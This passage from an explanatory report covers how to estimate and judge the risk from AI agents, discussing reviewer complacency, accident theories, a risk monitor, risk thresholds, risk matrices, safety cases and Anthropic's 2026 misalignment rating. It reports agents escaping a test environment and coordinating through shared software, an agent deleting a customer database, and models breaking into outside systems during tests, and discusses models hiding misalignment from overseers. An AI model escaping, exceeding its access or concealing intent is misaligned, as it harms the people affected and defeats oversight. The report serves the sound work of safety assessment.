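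Organizations learn less reliably from near misses. Madsen later found, with Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, that US airlines learned from near misses that looked dangerous but not from those that seemed harmless. The agents' first escapes from OpenAI's test environment, in May and June 2026, seem to have been treated as harmless.

People who use a system without trouble tend to watch it less. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes one reporter who, after years of covering cybersecurity, was wary of giving agents access to files and a browser, but within about a month had them doing expense reports and sorting email.

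Anthropic published larger-scale figures in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users of its coding agent let it act without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while very experienced users did so in over 40%. However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent that can't do much harm in a few seconds, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

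Attention can decline even in people who are trying. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff check luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. So although tools became 50 times rarer, the share of all images with a missed tool fell only about 12-fold.

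If people reviewing an agent's commands behave in the same way, they will check a safer agent less carefully, and accidents will fall by less than the agent's own error rate does. The supplier shouldn't assume that its customers' approval step will keep working as well as it did in the first month. It could test this by occasionally inserting a harmless fake error and seeing who notices, as some airports do with images of weapons.

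### Whether serious accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied Three Mile Island, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, which means one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. A nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely shuts down another. Extra safeguards don't necessarily help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare.

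Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, pointed to organisations that seemed to do much better than this theory implies. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, and called them high-reliability organisations. Staff there trained constantly, duplicated important checks and let the person who knew most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. They also rewarded people for admitting mistakes. When a seaman on one carrier reported losing a tool on the flight deck, officers sent the aircraft already in the air to bases on land while the crew searched for the tool. The next day the seaman received a formal commendation.

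Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and mostly sided with Perrow. In one of his cases, from the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm, which also sounded at other bases. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for pilots to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. No weapon exploded, so a defender of high reliability theory could count this as a success, which is one reason the dispute is so hard to settle.

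Applied to AI, Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will grow faster than use as companies connect more agents to one another and give them less time between decision and action. It also predicts that adding more AI checkers will reduce accidents less than hoped. OpenAI's agents fit Perrow's description of complexity well, since hundreds of them turned shared software into an unplanned message board.

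People who hold the high-reliability view expect accident rates to differ greatly between organisations that use the same model. They would put more weight on the on-call staff at OpenAI who saw an alert in June and decided that the test could continue. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has argued that organisations using AI where mistakes can kill should work as high-reliability organisations do. But the Berkeley researchers studied well-funded organisations with long experience of fairly stable equipment, whereas the furniture company has a few developers and gets a new version of its agent every three months.

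Perrow's argument therefore looks stronger for small companies that connect agents to everything, while a few large developers could plausibly become highly reliable if they were willing to pay for it. Incident data could eventually test this. The Berkeley researchers' view would gain support if careful companies had a tenth as many accidents per task as careless ones, and Perrow's would gain support if the accident rate rose with the number of interacting agents even at careful companies. Whichever theory is right, it is worth loosening the coupling, which a supplier can do at little expense, for instance by delaying deletions for 48 hours.

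### Updating the projection from monitoring

The supplier can check and revise its projection before a year has passed. Suppose it projected ten permanent losses a year but has only modest confidence in that figure, so it gives the projection the same weight as two real losses. At ten a year, two losses would take 0.2 years. Customers then report six losses in the first three months. Adding these to the two assumed losses gives eight in 0.45 years, or about 18 a year. This is a standard Bayesian calculation, which combines an earlier belief with new data according to the weight of each. It moves the estimate more than halfway towards the observed rate of 24 a year without relying entirely on one bad quarter.

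That calculation assumes that the true rate is constant, but it will change if the model, the tasks and the customers all keep changing. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a monitor that estimates a changing risk using only what the AI system receives and does. At each step, the monitor predicts the next exchange, then calculates a "surprise" score, which is higher the less probable the actual exchange was under the prediction. It uses the score to revise its estimates of four hidden quantities. One changes quickly and describes the current interaction, and three change slowly and describe the risk from the system's data, hardware and model. Separating them is meant to keep a brief anomaly from being mistaken for a lasting deterioration. Each slow quantity has a budget, and when the estimated risk exceeds it, the monitor can restrict or reconfigure the corresponding component.

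Their mathematics also shows how much a monitor can ever know about a moving target. In a simple case, one hidden risk level drifts at random and the monitor takes a noisy reading every week. Let q be the variance of the weekly drift and ω the variance of the noise in one reading. The variance of the monitor's error, Σ, then settles at the positive solution of:

Σ² + qΣ − qω = 0

If q is 1% of ω, Σ is about 9.5% of ω. The supplier would get the same precision from ten or eleven readings of a system that never changed. Running the monitor for ten years doesn't make it more precise than this, because the older readings describe a risk level that has since changed.

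Banerjee and Raju prove bounds on how long the monitor takes to detect a rise in risk and how often it raises a false alarm, but under demanding assumptions. The bound on detection time assumes that when the risk starts to climb, the monitor already knows the new value of the drift causing it, which a real supplier would still be trying to find out. The model also leaves out tools, human oversight and interactions between AI systems, which cause most of the problems with the simple multiplication. Banerjee and Raju call their three components a "deliberately restricted first approximation" and say that others could be added. Until then, the supplier would have to track the number of tasks, the commands in each, the agents' permissions and the customers' approvals separately.

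Monitoring is least useful for rare shared faults. Suppose the supplier thinks bad updates are equally likely to come once in 50 years or once in 500. After a full year without one, the probability that they come once in 50 years has fallen only from 50% to about 49.5%. The supplier would learn more in an afternoon by sending a deliberately bad update to a few test machines and timing how long its staff take to stop it.

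## Judging whether the estimated risk is acceptable

The supplier of the furniture company's agent now expects about 18 permanent losses of customer records a year. Whether it should keep selling the agent depends on more than that number. The losses may be tolerable if the agent saves thousands of shops a great deal of work, but not if a ten-minute change to the backups would prevent most of them. Regulators in older industries have made such judgements for decades, and some have expressed them as numbers.

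### Limits in other industries

One kind of limit is a maximum yearly chance of death for any one person. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that the British nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

Between those two figures, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Since 1949, British courts have held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In 2001 the UK's Health and Safety Executive valued preventing one death at about £1 million. For serious risks to the public, nuclear inspectors start by assuming that a precaution can cost up to ten times its benefit before it becomes grossly disproportionate. Suppose a better valve lasts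 30 years and removes a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a single death. It prevents 0.003 deaths on average, worth £3,000, so the operator should be ready to pay up to about £30,000 for it.

In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived this limit from the accident record. There had been roughly one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore set a limit of one in ten million per flight-hour for all such faults combined, and divided it among an assumed 100 possible faults per aircraft. AI developers have no comparable accident record from which to derive a limit.

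Neither limit distinguishes a hundred accidents that kill one person each from one accident that kills a hundred. For that, some regulators use an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. It is a risk curve with deaths in place of dollars. The traditional Dutch guideline for hazardous plants is:

F ≤ 0.001 / N²

Under the guideline, an accident that kills ten or more people may happen at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 or more at most once in 10 million. An accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer, so the guideline gives large accidents more weight than a limit on average deaths per year would.

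The Health and Safety Executive proposed in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people should be expected no more than once in 5,000 years at a single site. The Dutch formula sets the limit for the same accident at once in 2.5 million years, which is 500 times as strict. British operators must also keep reducing the risk below their limit where practicable, so the real gap is probably smaller. The difference comes from the two countries' choices about how much to spend on safety, not from any engineering fact.

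### Risk thresholds or capability limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues wanted AI developers to adopt such limits, called risk thresholds. They found no developer with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept, although 16 companies had just promised at a summit in Seoul to define when severe risks become intolerable. A developer might, for example, accept at most a one in 100,000 chance per year that a model causes an accident killing 50 people. It would also have to say whether the limit applies to each model or to the whole industry, because a hundred models each exactly at the limit would together cause about one such accident every 1,000 years.

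AI companies mostly set capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is an ability that requires certain safeguards once a model has it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first released in 2023, works this way, and so does OpenAI's policy. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

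The main argument for capability limits is that it is possible to test whether a model exceeds them. A developer can find out fairly quickly whether a model can break into a practice network. Estimating how often it would break into a real one requires a series of guesses, and expert panels' estimates of catastrophic AI risks differ by a factor of fifty or more.

The argument for risk thresholds is that people care about harm, and capability is only a proxy for it. Koessler and colleagues add that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to convince itself later that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. The limit also leaves the company free to choose better safeguards as they appear. But they concede that a company has a reason to produce a low risk estimate if its release depends on that estimate. Someone also has to decide how to weigh benefits against harms, how much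 the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. They think regulators have more right than companies to make these decisions.

They recommend combining the two by choosing a risk threshold, working out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and using those capabilities as the working limits. The supplier could do this with its event tree. Suppose it accepts at most five permanent losses per million tasks. The tree gives two if the agent can't reach the backups and nine if it can. The working limit is therefore the ability to find and use credentials nobody gave the agent. If a test shows that a new version has this ability, the supplier has to move the backups out of reach before selling that version.

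Work since then has mostly followed this pattern. In a framework published in 2025 by Siméon Campos and colleagues at the French organisation SaferAI, the developer first states how much risk it will tolerate. It then derives paired limits from that tolerance, so that when a test score passes one level, the safeguards must reach another. Under the EU's code of practice, also from 2025, developers define risk tiers by capability and may add risk estimates.

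A model can be within one kind of limit and past the other. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

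Developers can also redraft a capability limit more easily than it may appear. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which concerns misuse, used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic says its models may give attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review in the newsletter thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that any leading developer whose model crosses a line in a way that seems harmless will move the line. He also expects developers to hold back a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the line. He accepts that rules must sometimes loosen, but wants a much higher bar for changing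 them, especially when a decision is pending.

Capability limits are poorly suited to ordinary accidents. The agent at PocketOS was able to delete a database without any remarkable ability because somebody had left a token in a file. Such accidents are common enough to count, so a supplier can set a risk threshold for them now and use its own records to check whether it is meeting that threshold. Capability limits are more useful for disasters too rare to count, because nobody can test whether a risk threshold for those is being met.

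### How a risk matrix can mislead

Many organisations use neither kind of limit and rank their risks on a grid called a risk matrix. The assessor scores each hazard for likelihood and for severity, multiplies the scores, and deals with the highest first. Suppose each score covers a tenfold range. A likelihood of 2 means between 0.01 and 0.1 times a year, and 3 means between 0.1 and 1. A severity of 3 means a loss between $100,000 and $1 million, and 4 means between $1 million and $10 million. Here are two invented hazards for the supplier:

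| Hazard | Times per year | Loss each time | Matrix score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent emails a customer's price list to a competitor | 0.11 | $150,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | $16,500 |
| Bad update deletes records at many shops | 0.09 | $9,000,000 | 2 × 4 = 8 | $810,000 |

The matrix ranks the email first, although the bad update's expected loss is 49 times as high. The bands cause part of the error because they treat 0.09 and 0.11 as different but $1 million and $9 million as the same. Multiplying the scores adds to the error. Adding them makes more sense with tenfold bands, and here it gives a tie at 6, which is less wrong. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that a matrix can rank hazards worse than chance would when the frequent ones are mild and the rare ones severe, as is often the case.

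An assessor can also lower a hazard's score by splitting it into several hazards, without changing the total risk. If the supplier lists ten kinds of bad update, each expected 0.009 times a year, the likelihood rating of each drops to 1 and its score to 4.

Reporting "0.09 times a year" and "$9 million" side by side avoids these problems and shows the reader how the risk could be reduced. Releasing updates in stages would lower the $9 million, and better testing would lower the 0.09. A reader couldn't see either remedy from a score of 8.

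### What a safety case contains

Once there is a risk limit, someone has to show that the system stays within it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring one for every offshore oil and gas installation after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people.

The case starts with one main claim, which the writer divides into smaller claims until each can be supported directly by evidence. The supplier's main claim might be that the current version of its agent, at up to a million tasks a year, will cause no more than five permanent losses. The smaller claims would cover how often the agent sends destructive commands, how many of those the filter stops and how often backups work, each supported by its own test results. The case should also list its assumptions and the conditions under which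 it no longer applies.

In 2024, Joshua Clymer, David Krueger and colleagues described four types of argument that the risk from an advanced AI system is acceptable. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even though it could do harm. For much more capable systems, the developer can rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust.

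People can write a safety case to support a conclusion they already hold. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had left about 40% of the hazards open.

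A reviewer therefore looks for assumptions that the writer made without noticing. In the supplier's case, one is that the agent can't open the backups. The reviewer also looks for evidence that only seems independent. If the supplier's staff wrote the filter while reading the same logs they later tested it on, the test adds little evidence. The tests may also leave out some conditions, such as tasks that run for ten hours.

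### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, has most of the parts of a safety case. It covers models up to 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The section assesses the risk that a model will use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by corrupting safety research. Anthropic lists eight pathways to this harm. The definition excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, so the deletion at PocketOS would not count, and the rating does not cover most of the accidents a deployer worries about.

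Anthropic divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment and treats each one as a product:

risk = chance that it exists × harm expected if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic argues that the expected harm from misalignment already seen in its models is low. It thinks a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in general without anyone having noticed. It also rates the expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations as low, but with less confidence.

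Anthropic says these arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, but it chose "low" because the recent disclosures about models' behaviour in hacking tests had made it less certain. The Next Web describes this as a response to uncertainty rather than to new evidence. That distinction seems weak, since learning that models had broken into real companies unnoticed for months is evidence that Anthropic might be missing other things.

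Mowshowitz agrees with the overall rating of "low", partly because Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

The most important assumption is that the models lack strong covert capabilities, meaning that they can't plan or act against their overseers without leaving signs. Much of the other evidence is that no one has seen severe misalignment, which is reassuring only if a model couldn't hide it. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did, so the claims are not independent. Mowshowitz also doubts that addressing the eight listed pathways addresses the rest, because the developer prepared for exactly those eight.

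A lack of known incidents can mislead in the same way. METR reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later disclosed that an early version of the model had broken into outside systems during tests in January. Nobody had yet searched those tests for incidents when METR wrote its review.

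Model 2 had not been through the full set of checks that Anthropic runs before a release, and the company's most concrete task-based tests no longer detected gains in capability. The rating also came before Anthropic's detailed studies of the incidents.

The same report contains a clearer example of a hazard missing from an assessment. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models. Anthropic had overlooked those platforms in its February report, so it also corrected that month's rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". It found no clearly concerning misuse, but concluded that other unknown gaps of this kind were now more likely.

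### What a verbal scale leaves unclear

Readers can't tell whether "low" means one chance in 50 or one in 5,000, or whether it applies to a year or to a model's whole period of use. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" to be prevented means 60%, the chance of unprevented harm is 0.4%. If the same words mean 0.1% and 80%, it is 0.02%, a twentieth as much. Readers also can't tell whether the rating conflicts with the MIT panel's estimate of about 17% for a misalignment catastrophe by 2030, which covered AI worldwide.

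People can mean very different probabilities by the same phrase. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of their chiefs, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Anthropic's earlier ratings show how little a label can convey about risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk very low but not fully negligible. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher" than before, so the label stayed the same even though the risk had risen. In June the summary of the document released with Mythos 5 first gave the alignment risk as "low", which Anthropic (2026) corrected to "very low" to match a later section. Two months later, the change between these two labels made headlines.

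Because its rating was a single word, Anthropic could express greater uncertainty only by changing the whole rating. A rough range, even one spanning a factor of a hundred, would have been more useful because Anthropic could have widened it while keeping the same central estimate.

### A checklist for judging an assessment

A statement that outsiders reviewed the work is not enough to establish that the review was independent. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review of the misalignment section solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had far more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions, but readers have to take much of the support for them on trust.

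| Item | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Defined event | Would two people agree on whether it had happened? Which harms does the definition leave out? |
| Unit | Is the figure per command, per task, per model or per year? |
| Exposure | How much use does it assume, and with what permissions? |
| Data | Which inputs come from counts, which from tests and which from judgement? |
| Range | How wide is it, and does it allow for shared causes and weak sources? |
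| Missing hazards | Who searched for them, what did they exclude, and what did the last list miss? |
| Independence | Who paid the assessor, what could they see, and who could delete their findings? |
| Trigger for a new assessment | Which new model, permission, level of use or incident would reopen it before the next scheduled date? |
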